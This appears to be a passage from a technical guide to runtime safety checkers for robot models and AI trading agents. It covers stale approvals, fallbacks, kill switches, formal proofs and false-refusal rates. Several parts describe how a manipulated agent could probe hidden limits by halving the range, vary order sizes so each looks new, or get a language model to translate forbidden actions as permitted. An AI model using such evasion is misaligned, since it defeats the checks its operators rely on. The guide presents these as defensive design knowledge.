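A robot might receive its actions in chunks and execute them at 20 Hz. The model takes 100 ms to compute a chunk from a camera image, and a checker takes another 10 ms to approve it. The robot then carries out five actions, which takes 250 ms. When it finishes, the image is 360 ms old, and a hand moving at 1 m/s could have moved 36 cm. *FASTER* (2026) describes this as a gap between perception and execution. Faster approval would help little here, because the check accounts for only 10 of the 360 ms.

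Other software can also change a chunk after the filter approves it. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) describes a method that makes the robot follow the model's path faster than planned. At twice the speed, the braking distance is four times as long, so a filter that tested the original timing may have approved an unsafe motion. Switching between chunks can also make the motion jump, even if each chunk is smooth by itself. The check should therefore come after all such changes and include the transition from the current motion.

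Barrier functions have the same problem between tests. The theory requires the barrier condition to hold at every instant, whereas a computer tests it at intervals and keeps sending the same command in between. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, count this among the practical challenges of the method. In the gripper example, the barrier rule caps the speed at $\alpha h$, where $h$ is the distance left before the gripper breaches its required clearance. If the robot holds that speed for a time $T$, the distance shrinks to

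$$h_{\text{next}} = h - \alpha h T = (1 - \alpha T)\,h$$

so $\alpha T$ must not exceed 1. With $\alpha = 6$ per second and $h = 0.20$ m, the filter allows 1.2 m/s. With a test every 0.05 s, the gripper loses 30% of the remaining distance per step and never uses it up, provided it can change speed instantly. With one test per chunk of 0.25 s, it travels 0.30 m. That uses up the 0.20 m and the 0.10 m clearance, and the gripper hits the bottle.

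In trading, the lagging data are often the account's totals. Suppose a program sends 1,000 orders a second for 500 shares each, and its checker refreshes the account's position every 10 ms. Just after a refresh, a trader's manual order uses up the last of the position limit. Ten more orders from the program can pass before the next refresh because each still fits within the limit when checked against the old position. Together they can take the account 5,000 shares over the limit. Deutsche Börse allows at most 250 transactions a second per session, but a firm can open many sessions, and four are enough to reach 1,000 a second.

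The gap can also open long after an order has reached the market. Nandi and colleagues' aggregate checker applies its cap on open orders only when a new order arrives. If the normal quantity at the best price is 10 lots, the cap allows 20. If other traders then withdraw half their orders, the normal quantity falls to 5 lots. The 20 open lots are now four times that quantity, but the checker doesn't test them again.

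### Remedies for outdated approvals

To keep the worst-case position current, the checker can reserve exposure at the moment of approval. For purchases, this could look as follows:

```
approve(order):
    lock(account):                       # one order at a time
        if position + reserved + order.quantity > limit:
            return REFUSED
        reserved = reserved + order.quantity
    return approval(order, lifetime = 50 ms)
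```

The lock prevents two orders from using the same remaining room. When an order trades, the checker moves its quantity from `reserved` to `position` in a single step. It releases the reservation if the exchange rejects the order or confirms a cancellation. If an approval expires, the checker must confirm that the gateway didn't send the order before releasing the reservation, because the order may have reached the market just before the approval expired.

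In the earlier example, reservation stops the program from using the same room under the limit ten times. It doesn't account for the trader's manual order until the next refresh, so if the old total left room for 500 shares, the account could still end up 500 shares over the limit. To prevent this, the manual order has to go through the same checker. A firm can also divide the limit among its sessions, as brokers do among exchanges, so that no session has to wait for a central count.

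Reservations still need to be checked against the exchange's records. Deutsche Börse recommends its fastest data feed for quick decisions and tracking positions, but tells firms to confirm trades through a slower, separate notification. A checker can use the fast messages to update its total at once, then correct any differences when the confirmed trades arrive.

A builder can calculate how long an approval may last. If a robot has 5 cm of spare clearance and a hand may move at 1 m/s, an approval can last no more than 50 ms, and the robot's own motion shortens this limit. Expiry also requires accurate clocks. If the checker's clock runs 20 ms ahead of the gateway's, an approval meant to last 50 ms will last 70 ms.

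Another remedy is to repeat the check close to the point of execution. On a robot, a filter next to the joint controller can test each action in an approved chunk against new measurements. In a trading system, the gateway can check the price and the position limit again just before it sends an order. It should also recheck open orders at regular intervals and cancel any that no longer pass.

Some delay always remains, so the checker needs a margin for it. Garg and colleagues show how to shrink the safe set when the measured state may be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$. If $h$ is a distance, the filter can subtract $\varepsilon$ from it. Suppose the filter measures $h = 0.20$ m in an image that is 0.1 s old, and someone may have pushed the bottle toward the gripper at up to 0.5 m/s since then. The bottle could be 0.05 m closer, so the filter should use $h = 0.15$ m. With $\alpha = 2$, this lowers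 the speed cap from 0.4 to 0.3 m/s. If the bottle is still moving, the filter must also include its speed in the barrier condition.

### When the check misses its deadline

A missing verdict must never count as approval. The component that receives the command should run the timer, because a crashed checker can't report that it is late. If the timer runs out on an order, the gateway doesn't send it. A moving robot still needs a command, and repeating the last one would continue the motion without a check. The joint controller should instead switch to a stopping motion that the checker approved earlier, like the one a predictive filter stores at every step.

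The receiving component should also discard verdicts that arrive after the deadline. If commands arrive every 50 ms and each check takes 60 ms, a checker that works through all of them falls another 10 ms behind with each command. After 100 commands, its verdicts are one second late. A robot's checker should drop older waiting commands and test only the newest. An order checker must not silently drop an order, so it should report each expired order as not sent.

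Stopping for every missed deadline can make a robot unusable. The KNOWS filter, for example, needs almost all of its 50 ms period, so a slight slowdown is enough to miss a deadline. A builder can allow one missed step if the safety margin covers it. The predictive filter in the gripper example allowed 0.8 m/s, with one step of 0.05 s before braking. If it has to allow for two steps, the condition becomes

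$$0.10\,v + \frac{v^2}{4} \leq 0.20$$

and the highest safe speed drops to about 0.72 m/s. A second miss in a row should then trigger the stop. The builder should log every miss, since a growing number may be the first sign that the computer is overloaded.

### When a slow check is affordable

An AI agent that trades a few times a day can afford a check that takes seconds or even a minute. Suppose it wants to buy $1,000 of a stock whose price typically moves by 2% over a trading day of 6.5 hours. If price changes are random, the typical move grows with the square root of time. During a ten-second check, it is

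$$2\% \times \sqrt{\frac{10}{23{,}400}} \approx 0.04\%$$

or about 40 cents on this order, and the price is as likely to fall as to rise. Waiting a minute for a person's approval would involve a typical move of about a dollar. That is a small price if the check might catch a wrong ticker or a purchase the customer didn't want.

The calculation doesn't apply to a market maker, whose orders anyone can fill. If the price changes while a slow check holds up a cancellation, faster traders will fill the old order at the market maker's expense. These losses don't average out, which is another reason to let cancellations through without delay. An agent that trades on breaking news also loses more than estimated, because other traders are reacting to the same news.

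Robots have time for slow checks before a motion starts, or whenever waiting is safe. An arm standing still with an empty gripper can wait five seconds while a language model checks its plan. An arm holding a pan of hot oil over a stove may not be able to wait safely, so the model should check the plan before the arm lifts the pan.

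## Deciding what happens when an action is refused

If a checker refuses a motion while an arm is holding a pan of hot oil over a stove, the arm still has to do something with the pan, and both holding it there and setting it down carry risks. A refused order can also leave a trading account in a riskier state than before the agent began.

The builder has to choose the fallback before the action starts, because some actions can make the fallback impossible. A drone can hover after a refusal, but only until its battery runs out. Landing from 60 m at 2 m/s takes 30 seconds, so the checker has to refuse any leg of the flight that would leave less than 30 seconds of charge plus a margin. It also has to refuse while the drone is still above a place where it can land, because once the drone is over a lake with ten seconds of charge left, neither allowing nor refusing the next action is safe.

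### Fallbacks for robots

| Fallback | Right when | Wrong when |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | The robot can stay there without harm | It is pressing on someone, or holding still drains its battery |
| Slow down | The path is safe and only the speed is in doubt | The path leads into the obstacle |
| Retreat | The way back is clear | Someone has stepped in behind the arm |
| Controlled stop | Motion is the danger and there is room to brake | The robot needs to keep moving to stay upright |
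| Backup controller | The robot has to keep moving to stay safe | The backup relies on the sensor that has failed |

A robot arm usually holds still when an action is refused, but this is wrong if the gripper has pinned a worker's hand to the table. The motors keep up the pressure, and cutting their power may not help because the brakes then lock the arm in place. The arm should back off a few centimeters, and workers need a way to free a trapped hand without the motors.

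Slowing down suits cases where the data have become less reliable. *フィジカルAIの次の焦点は「安全」へ* (Nakamura, 2026) describes Halos for Robotics, a safety system that Nvidia announced in June. Cameras around the factory watch workers and vehicles, and the system slows or stops a robot when necessary. It also returns the robot to a safe state if a blocked camera or a change in lighting makes perception unreliable. The safe state depends on the robot, however, and the first company to adopt Halos, Agility Robotics, makes a humanoid called Digit that walks on two legs.

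### Robots that fall when they lose power

A humanoid robot at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing lost its remote connection during a live demonstration and collapsed onto its back. According to Mint's *All alone with a robot*, its limbs kept jerking, and staff had to pin it down to switch it off. Its motors still had power after it lost its balance, so it could have hit anyone who came near to help.

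Cutting the power earlier would only have changed how it fell. A standing robot behaves roughly like a pole balanced on its end. If its center of mass is at height $l$ and starts a distance $x_0$ to one side of its support, then without balance control the distance grows as

$$x(t) = x_0 \cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/l}\right)$$

With $l = 1$ m, an offset of 2 cm becomes about 23 cm within a second. Real legs also buckle at the knees. Brandt, in *Dynamische Roboter und funktionale Sicherheit*, warns that a power cut, a defect or a software fault can topple such a machine, and that a fall is a hazard when the robot weighs more than 30 kg. Brandt is chief technology officer of Universal Robots, which sells robot arms and has an interest in this argument, but the physics supports it.

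A walking robot therefore needs a fallback that keeps its balance controller running. The robot might finish its step, put both feet down, and then crouch or sit before the power goes off. The balance controller is then part of the safety function, so it has to work even if the model that chooses the robot's tasks crashes.

The planned standard for these machines is ISO 25785-1. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* defines them as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The definition covers robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels, which avoids a dispute over what counts as a humanoid.

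ZDNet Korea reported in February 2026 that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on the standard. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the US trade association A3, said the project had won approval in May 2025 and was due to publish around May 2028. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, gives a three-year timeline from July 2025 in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, which leads to nearly the same date. By June 2026 the committee was reviewing the text as a committee draft. It still needs an ISO-wide vote and final approval. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel project, begun in January 2026, to adopt the text as a European standard.

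Even once published, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict public access, so it won't cover household robots. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person controls remotely, and the hazards of loads such as acids or molten metal. A separate Part 2 will deal with complete installations. Until then, a company that puts a humanoid in a factory has to justify its own choice of fallback.

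### Approved exit states

A robot may also have to stop because it has lost permission to continue, for example when a shift ends, a customer cancels a job, or a security team suspects that someone has tampered with the model. In *Physical AI Safety*, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) proposed that industrial robots have an approved exit state for such cases, because stopping a physical action halfway can create its own risks.

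For the arm that puts a bottle in a tray, the plan might look like this:

| Point in the task | Exit when permission ends |
|---|---|
| Moving toward the bottle | Brake and hold |
| Closing the gripper | Open it and back away |
| Carrying the bottle | Set it down on a marked spot, then hold |
| Letting go in the tray | Finish letting go and back away |

Gill-Lakhowal distinguishes withdrawn permission from a fault or a hazard. When permission is withdrawn and nothing dangerous is happening, the arm has time to set the bottle down. If a worker reaches into its path during the exit, the protective stop takes over. A motion can also be safe but unauthorized, so a checker that tests only for collisions would let the model keep working after losing permission.

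Many plants already have some exits. These may come from PackML, a standard set of states for packaging machines, from ISA-88, a standard for batch processes, or from the positions that valves take when power fails. Gill-Lakhowal advises plants to check what these exits cover. A state called "held", for example, doesn't by itself determine where an arm leaves a bottle. He also wants engineers to withdraw permission at random points in a task, compare the robot's behavior with the plan, and record how quickly the withdrawal reaches the actuator and who approved the exit.

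A simple stored program can carry out the exit, which shouldn't be left to the model that has just lost its permission. The checker still has to test the program's motions against current measurements, because another bottle may be standing on the marked spot.

### A fallback that acts late and briefly

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which saved the unconscious student pilot in 2016, has flown on US Air Force F-16s since 2014. Its designers had to keep it from interfering with legitimate flying, because fighter pilots fly low and dive on purpose. If it pulled up too early, it would disrupt their missions and they would switch it off.

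Suppose a jet dives at an angle of 30 degrees and 250 m/s, and the fallback pulls up at five times the force of gravity. About one of those five goes into opposing gravity, which leaves roughly 39 m/s² to bend the flight path. The path then has a radius of $250^2/39 \approx 1{,}600$ m, and the jet loses

$$1{,}600 \times (1 - \cos 30°) \approx 210 \text{ m}$$

before it is level. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 125 m. In a dive of 60 degrees, the total is about 1,000 m. A fixed minimum height of 1,000 m would cover both dives but would also forbid level flight at 300 m. By predicting the recovery from the jet's current motion and comparing it with the terrain, the system can wait until little height is left to spare.

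A jet's automatic ground-collision avoidance system takes over to avoid a crash, then hands control back once the jet is clear of the ground. This works if the pilot can continue from wherever the maneuver ends. Intervening late also requires accurate predictions. A robot arm near people needs a much larger safety margin because a worker's hand, unlike terrain, can move.

### When a learned model can't carry on

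Unlike a pilot, a learned robot model may be unable to continue from an unfamiliar position. It learned from demonstrations, and a filter's correction can push the arm into positions that none of them contained. The model's next commands are then unreliable, and the robot avoids a collision but fails at its task.

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, tested this on a real Franka Panda arm. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or push a drawer shut, and an obstacle always blocked the direct path. The team used two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, with a barrier-function filter built like AEGIS.

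Every model learned from 200 demonstrations per task. Fifty were ordinary, and the other 150 differed between versions. In one version they were also ordinary, with obstacles on the table but out of the way. In another they followed varied paths, such as curves or detours to the left and right, with no obstacles. In the last, a person steered the arm over or around an obstacle that blocked the path. The results table shows how many of 20 attempts succeeded.

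| Added demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Off | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Ordinary | On | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Varied paths | On | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Obstacle avoidance | On | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Without the filter, the arm collided in every attempt, including the successful ones. With it, the arm never collided, but π0.5 trained on ordinary demonstrations almost never finished the task. Training it on more varied demonstrations raised its success rate to between 65% and 90%.

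With 20 attempts per figure, chance could explain the gap between 65% and 75%, but not the one between 5% and 65%. The variety of the added demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Huang and colleagues added 50 demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 still put the sponge in the basket in 50% of attempts if the demonstrations used varied paths and 60% if they showed obstacle avoidance. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks. After training on 100 obstacle-avoidance demonstrations with the sponge and 100 ordinary ones with the drawer, a model closed the drawer in 65% of attempts.

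Huang and colleagues explain the gain with a short proof. Let $p_0$ be the distribution of situations in ordinary demonstrations, $p_\nu$ the distribution in the added ones, and $p_S$ the distribution the robot meets with the filter on. If a share $\beta$ of the data is new, the distance $d$ between the combined data and $p_S$ satisfies

$$d \leq (1-\beta)\,d(p_0, p_S) + \beta\, d(p_\nu, p_S)$$

So new demonstrations bring the training data closer to what the robot will meet if they are closer to it than the ordinary demonstrations are. The experiments support the claims that varied paths meet this condition and that closer data lead to more success, but only for two tabletop tasks, and the proof establishes neither claim.

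The perfect collision record also calls for caution, because collisions still occurred with AEGIS in 22% and 31% of simulated episodes. Most of the scenes behind the perfect record had a single obstacle in an obvious place, which probably made it much easier to find. Training on better data didn't make the filter unnecessary. Without the filter, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of sponge attempts after training on varied paths and in 65% after training on obstacle avoidance. These figures fell to 50% and 35% under conditions unlike those in training.

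A builder who can't retrain the model can have the filter slow the arm along the path the model chose instead of pushing it sideways. This keeps the arm in familiar positions, but as Huang and colleagues note, it can't get the arm past an obstacle that blocks the path.

### Half-finished trades

Refusing a trading order can also leave the account in a state that nobody planned. Suppose an agent buys 200 shares at $50 and intends to sell short $10,000 of an index fund to limit its losses if the whole market falls. If the shares and the fund both drop by 4%, the shares lose $400 and the short sale gains $400. But if the purchase goes through and the checker then refuses the short sale because the account is not allowed to borrow shares, the same drop leaves the account $400 worse off than if it had made neither trade.

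The checker can avoid this by testing the orders as a group and releasing them only if every state in which the group could get stuck is acceptable. If the agent sends $n$ orders together, any subset may fill, which gives $2^n$ possible outcomes. If it sends each order only after the previous one has filled, there are $n + 1$. For five orders, that is 6 outcomes to test instead of 32. Partial fills add more outcomes, so the agent should size the hedge to the shares it got.

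The order most likely to fail should usually go first, because if it fails, there is nothing to undo. An exception is an order that would be dangerous on its own, such as a short sale with no limit on its loss.

If the hedge still fails, someone has to decide whether to keep the shares. Selling them at 5 cents below the purchase price costs $10 plus fees. Keeping them for a day risks a typical move of perhaps 2%, or $200 in either direction. Selling is better unless the hedge can go through soon.

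### Halting an account

Broader responses have their own conditions:

| Response | Right when | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse one order | The order is wrong, and the account is safe without it | Other orders and holdings |
| Cancel open orders | They rest on a price or plan that no longer holds | Holdings, and trades made before the cancellation arrives |
| Halt the account | Nobody can trust the proposer or its records | Holdings, whose value keeps changing |
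| Reduce the position | The holding itself could lose too much, and its size and price are known | A smaller holding and the cost of selling |

Reducing a position is the only response in the table that requires new trades, so it is a poor reaction to a broken price feed. Selling a large holding at once can also push the price down. An automatic stop after a set loss, like Coinbase's, is safer if it halts trading than if it sells everything.

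During a halt, the firm should normally still be able to cancel orders and reduce its holdings. A cancellation can't create a trade. A sale that reduces a holding lowers the amount at risk, and blocking it could leave the firm holding a falling stock.

A checker needs a precise test for "reduces". If the account holds $x$ shares and already has open orders to sell $S$, a further sale of $q$ shares qualifies only if

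$$q \leq x - S$$

If an account holds 600 shares and has open sell orders for 400, the checker can accept a sale of 200 more. A sale of 300 could leave the account short by 100 shares if all the orders fill. This test is enough only when the shares aren't part of a hedge. If they are, selling them leaves the short position unhedged, so the checker also needs the whole-account loss calculation from the example with the two puts. Price collars should stay on throughout.

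Canceling an order can also raise the risk. Suppose the agent protected its 200 shares with an order to sell if the price falls to $45, which limits the loss to about $1,000 unless the price drops straight past that level. A kill switch that cancels every order removes this protection. The switch should first cancel orders that could enlarge a position and leave protective ones in place until a person has reviewed them. If the shares are sold in the meantime, the protective order must be canceled too, or it could open a short position.

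A kill switch that stops only the agent leaves its open orders at the exchange. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* makes the same point about payment instructions that an agent has already sent. It also cites August guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may have to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines that run their models. In a trading system, the switch should revoke the agent's permission to submit orders but leave open a separate connection for cancellations, because the firm can't cancel its open orders if the switch cuts its only connection to the broker.

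In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky suggests a drill for network operators. Staff give a test agent several harmless simulated tasks, withdraw its permission halfway, and check independently whether queued actions and tasks delegated to other agents have stopped. A trading firm could run the same drill on a practice account, withdrawing permission when a hedge is half filled.

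### Retry loops and reasons for refusal

After a refusal, many proposers propose much the same action again. A robot model that receives almost the same image 50 ms later will probably propose almost the same motion, and the filter will refuse or shrink it again. At 20 Hz, the robot can go through 40 refusals in two seconds without moving. The controller should count refusals and hand the task to a planner or a person if the robot makes no progress. It should also discard the rest of an action chunk after a large correction, because the model calculated those actions for a path that the arm is no longer on.

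A language model can change its proposal in response to the reason for a refusal. That is useful when the reason is specific. In the earlier example, an account held 6,000 shares, had open orders to buy 3,000 more, and could hold at most 10,000. If the agent proposes to buy another 2,000, the checker could reply:

```
verdict:           refused
reason:            worst_case_position
order_sent:        no
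retry:             only_with_changes
largest_accepted:  1000
attempts_left:     2
```

The agent can now buy 1,000 shares or not place the order. If the message were only "Order rejected", the agent would have to guess, and it might try another account or split the order. The `retry` field should read `never` for a product that the account may not trade, and give a waiting time for an outdated price. If a connection fails after the order has been sent, `order_sent` must read `unknown`, and the agent must look up the order's status before it does anything else.

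Revealing exact limits also helps an agent manipulated by an attacker, since it can place orders just below them. Hiding the limits alone gives little protection. An agent that knows only that a limit lies between $0 and $10,000 can find it to within $10 in ten attempts by halving the range each time. Limiting the number of attempts gives more protection, provided that the checker counts all refusals for the same stock or task together. Otherwise, the agent can vary the quantity to make each order look new. A limit on total exposure has to be safe even if the agent knows its exact value.

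If the problem is temporary, the agent should wait longer after each failure before trying again. If it waits one second, then two, then four and so on, it makes six attempts in the first minute, compared with 60 at one per second. A random extra delay keeps many agents from retrying at the same moment after an outage.

The checker also has to report what it changed. If it trims an order from 2,000 shares to 1,000 and returns only "accepted", the agent's record will be wrong by 1,000 shares, and its next hedge will be twice as large as it should be. When an order is part of a plan, refusing it and explaining why is usually better than trimming it, because the agent or its owner can then reconsider the whole plan.

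## Verifying the checker

A precise reason for a refusal helps only if the refusal was correct. Even a rule as simple as "no transfer above $1,000", which could have saved Lobstar Wilde's tokens, can fail in four ways. The owner may not be able to afford a $1,000 loss. The code may compare the limit with the number of tokens instead of their value. The price feed may be wrong, or the bot may have a second wallet that the checker doesn't cover. A builder needs different evidence to rule out each one.

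| Question | Suitable method | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Are the rules right? | Review of hazards and past accidents by people who know the site or market | Hazards nobody has thought of |
| Does the code implement them? | Formal proof, or tests with known answers | Whether the rules suit the real world |
| Are the inputs true? | Comparison with an independent sensor or record | Errors that both sources share |
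| Is every action checked? | Attempts to get around the checker, and matching of executed actions to approvals | Actions that appear in no record |

Matching actions to approvals takes little effort and is often neglected. A trading firm can compare each day's trades in the broker's records with the approvals its checker issued. A trade without a matching approval reveals a way around the checker, even one that nobody knew existed. An engineer can likewise compare a robot's joint controller log with its checker's approvals.

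Strong evidence on one question about a checker doesn't make up for missing evidence on another. The proof behind the AEGIS filter is valid, for example, but the simulated arm still hit obstacles that the filter had located incorrectly.

### Proving a rule and monitoring its assumptions

A formal proof is a mathematical argument that software can check step by step. Unlike tests, which cover only the cases someone tries, a proof covers every case that a model of the system allows, even if there are infinitely many. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) starts from such a proof and derives the conditions that a checker must test while the machine runs.

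Their main example is a water tank that must never overflow. A controller measures the level $x$ and sets the net inflow $f$, which is negative when the tank drains. It runs again after $\varepsilon$ seconds at the latest. If the tank holds $m$ litres and can drain at 1 litre per second, the controller may choose any flow that satisfies

$$-1 \leq f \leq \frac{m - x}{\varepsilon}$$

At worst, the flow continues for the full $\varepsilon$ seconds and adds $m - x$ litres, which fills the tank exactly. Every cycle that starts at a safe level therefore ends at a safe level, so the tank never overflows, however long the controller runs.

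If the tank holds 10 litres and contains 9, and the controller runs every two seconds, the highest permitted inflow is 0.5 litres per second. An inflow of 0.8 litres per second would raise the level to 10.6 litres before the controller runs again. A checker that tested only whether the level was between 0 and 10 litres would react after the tank had overflowed, so Mitsch and Platzer reject the safety condition itself as a test.

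ModelPlex instead derives three monitors from the model:

- The controller monitor tests each command before it takes effect. It would refuse the inflow of 0.8.
- The model monitor compares the result with the model. After two seconds at 0.4 litres per second, the tank should contain 9.8 litres. If the gauge shows 9.9, the proof no longer applies, and a fallback takes over.
- The prediction monitor assumes that the real flow may differ from the model by a stated amount. If that amount is 0.05 litres per second, the highest permitted inflow falls from 0.5 to 0.45.

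Mitsch and Platzer ran the first two monitors in a simulation. Four seconds in, the controller requested too much inflow, and the controller monitor had the tank drained instead. Later, an extra 0.05 litres per second flowed in for two seconds. The controller monitor missed this because the command was fine, but the model monitor detected it at the next cycle. The tank stayed safe only because the disturbance was small. No monitor can guarantee safety if there is no limit on how far reality can differ from the model.

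The model monitor can also help detect false inputs. At Buncefield, a monitor given the inflow would have predicted a rising level and could have raised an alarm within minutes of the gauge freezing. No model is exact, though, so a builder has to allow some slack. With a slack of 0.05 litres per second, a gauge that falls behind by 0.04 litres every second never triggers the monitor, yet it is off by 2 litres after 50 seconds. The guarantee holds for the measured state, as *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) makes explicit, and the real state may differ.

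Engineers don't have to derive the conditions by hand, because the theorem prover KeYmaera X can turn the models into ordinary arithmetic that a small computer can evaluate quickly. The controller monitor for the water tank contains 12 operators, such as additions and comparisons, compared with 78 for a cruise control, 108 for a ground robot and 163 for a speed limiter. With the faster of two methods, the prover took between 0.3 and 23.4 seconds to produce each monitor. Model monitors were harder to produce. An older version of the tool, which needed manual work, produced one with 19,850 operators for the speed limiter, and the new version could not yet handle all such cases.

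A programmer or compiler can introduce errors when turning the checker's arithmetic into a program. In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) extended the proof to the executable code and tested the result on commodity robot hardware. The proof still depends on the physical model matching the real surroundings, which their monitors check as the robot runs.

One proof can also cover several controllers. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of safety rules for self-driving cars, proves a broad range of driving decisions safe and then derives specific controllers that stay within this range. A builder can therefore change how a car drives without redoing the proof. But such a proof doesn't show that the range accounts for every hazard that matters. For example, a controller proved to keep a tank from overflowing could still let it run dry and ruin its pump.

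### Proving that an order complies

*Type-Checked Compliance* (Rashie, 2026) proposes applying formal proof to AI agents in finance. The design uses Lean 4, a programming language in which a small core program, the kernel, checks mathematical proofs. The checker turns each proposed order into a statement that the order complies with the firm's policy. If the kernel accepts a proof of that statement, the order goes out. Otherwise, the checker blocks it.

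Rashie's example of a policy is "Do not execute trades exceeding 10% of the firm's available daily capital." In Lean, the rule and the proof for an $80,000 order could look like this:

```lean
def withinLimit (value capital : Nat) : Prop :=
  10 * value ≤ capital

example : withinLimit 80000 1000000 := by
  unfold withinLimit; omega
```

The proof fails if $120,000 replaces $80,000. The software may also fail to find a proof for a complicated order that the rules permit. Blocking orders without a proof is the right default, but it can add false refusals.

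A language model still does the hardest part, which is translating the English policy into Lean before trading starts. The model is part of Aristotle, a Harmonic AI system that also uses proof search. Lean rejects a translation that contains a logical error, but it cannot check whether the translation matches what the compliance officer meant. For instance, the 10% policy could limit each trade or the day's total. If the officer meant the day's total, the version above would still accept ten trades of $100,000 on $1 million of capital, and the kernel would correctly prove that each one complies.

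Rashie identifies translation as the design's main vulnerability. An attacker who gets the model to translate a forbidden action as a permitted one will receive a valid proof for it. Rashie's remedies include a fixed table that links financial terms to Lean symbols, and a sandbox that isolates the checker from the rest of the computer. The sandbox won't stop a wrongly approved order, because approved orders are supposed to leave it. A simpler protection is to have a person write test cases before the translation, such as "refuse the second of two $60,000 orders placed on the same day", and run them against the finished rule.

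Rashie links to code and a live demonstration but reports no measurements of the system, such as how often the translation is wrong or how long an order takes. The headline figure of 5 microseconds comes from Amazon Web Services, which timed how long a Lean model of its access-control language, Cedar, takes to evaluate a request. An order checker would also need a new proof for every order, since the order's value and the remaining capital are known only when the order is placed. Rashie's plan sets a target of less than a millisecond for this step.

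For a single comparison, a proof adds little, because an ordinary `if` statement would give the same verdict. Proof is more valuable for statements about all possible orders. Amazon proved, for example, that a rule in Cedar that forbids an action always overrides one that permits it. A trading firm could prove a similar statement about the checker that reserves exposure when it approves a purchase:

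$$\text{position} + \text{reserved} \leq \text{limit}$$

The checker tests this inequality before approving an order, a trade leaves the total unchanged, and a cancellation lowers it. The inequality therefore holds after any number of orders in any sequence, if the starting position is right and every purchase goes through the checker. Trying to prove this can also expose a forgotten case. For example, if a customer can enlarge an approved order without a new reservation, the proof will fail until the programmer fixes the code.

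### A fallback that nobody has proved safe

A checker with the Simplex architecture relies on a fallback controller that engineers have verified in advance. Many of the most capable controllers, such as neural networks, are too hard to verify. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) introduces black-box Simplex, which allows an unverified fallback and does more checking at run time instead. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, which are machines under software control.) At each step:

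1. The proposer suggests the next command.
2. The fallback controller suggests a complete sequence of commands to follow it, ending in a state where the machine can remain safe.
3. The checker simulates the command and then the sequence.
4. If the whole path is safe, the machine carries out the command, and the checker stores the sequence. If not, or if time runs out, the machine carries out the next command of the sequence stored earlier.

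Black-box Simplex lets a planner propose a new escape maneuver at every step. If a neural network proposes swinging a robot arm aside and the simulated path hits a shelf, the checker rejects that maneuver and the arm keeps the previous one. The predictive filter for robot arms works in much the same way, but with a fixed fallback such as full braking. Both systems must start with one tested escape maneuver.

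In simulated case studies, the method prevented collisions among groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands. It also prevented collisions within teams of robots using model-predictive control, which repeatedly optimizes a short plan.

This method requires simulating the whole escape at every step. A poor fallback also makes the machine less useful, since the proposer can act only when the fallback has found a safe way out. The guarantee depends on the simulation's accuracy. If a real jet turns more slowly than the simulated one, the stored escape may lead to a collision. The builder has to verify the simulator and the code that compares the path with obstacles, but not the neural network.

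### How much testing can show

If a checker fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent hours is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which such a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand hours without a failure, about six weeks of continuous operation, shows only that the failure rate is probably below one in 333 hours. To show a rate below $10^{-6}$ per hour, where the band for PL d begins, a builder needs three million failure-free hours. That would take one robot 342 years, or a hundred robots almost three and a half years. A single failure during the test raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours.

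The hours also have to be independent and resemble real use. A hundred robots that repeat the same task in the same lighting will all miss the same failures. Strictly, the count restarts whenever someone changes the checker's code.

A builder can save time by measuring two things separately: how often the proposer suggests something unsafe, and how often the checker misses it. If 3,000 hours of operation contain no unsafe proposal, the upper bound for the proposer is one per 1,000 hours. If the checker then catches all of 3,000 unsafe test actions, the upper bound for its misses is one in 1,000. Together these give

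$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-6} \text{ per hour}$$

with at least 90% confidence, because each bound has a 5% chance of being wrong. The shortcut works only if the test actions resemble the unsafe actions that the proposer would really suggest, and someone has to invent most of them. The bound for the proposer also expires when its developer retrains it.

### How many refusals are right

Suppose 1 action in 10,000 is unsafe. The checker catches 99% of unsafe actions and wrongly refuses 1% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 actions, the average result is:

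| | Refused | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unsafe action | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 9,999 safe actions | 99.99 | 9,899.01 |

The share of refusals that are right is

$$\frac{0.99}{0.99 + 99.99} \approx 1\%$$

At 20 actions a second, a robot performs 10,000 actions in 500 seconds, so the checker refuses a safe action about every five seconds, correctly refuses an unsafe one about every eight minutes, and misses an unsafe one about every 14 hours. People who work with such a robot will soon assume that every stop is a mistake, much as the Therac-25 operator in Tyler had got used to harmless pauses.

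For half of the refusals to be right, the checker could wrongly refuse only about 0.01% of safe actions. But for an AI agent that places ten orders a day, the original 1% would mean one false refusal every ten days, which is tolerable. Builders should therefore measure false refusals per hour or day of operation as well as per action. They should also count consecutive refusals with the same cause as a single event, since a shadow that the checker mistakes for a hand can produce dozens in a row.

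Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a checker. The checker in the example is right about 99% of the time, but one that passed every action would be right 99.99% of the time.

### A test plan

The tests below go from the least risky to those that need a working checker:

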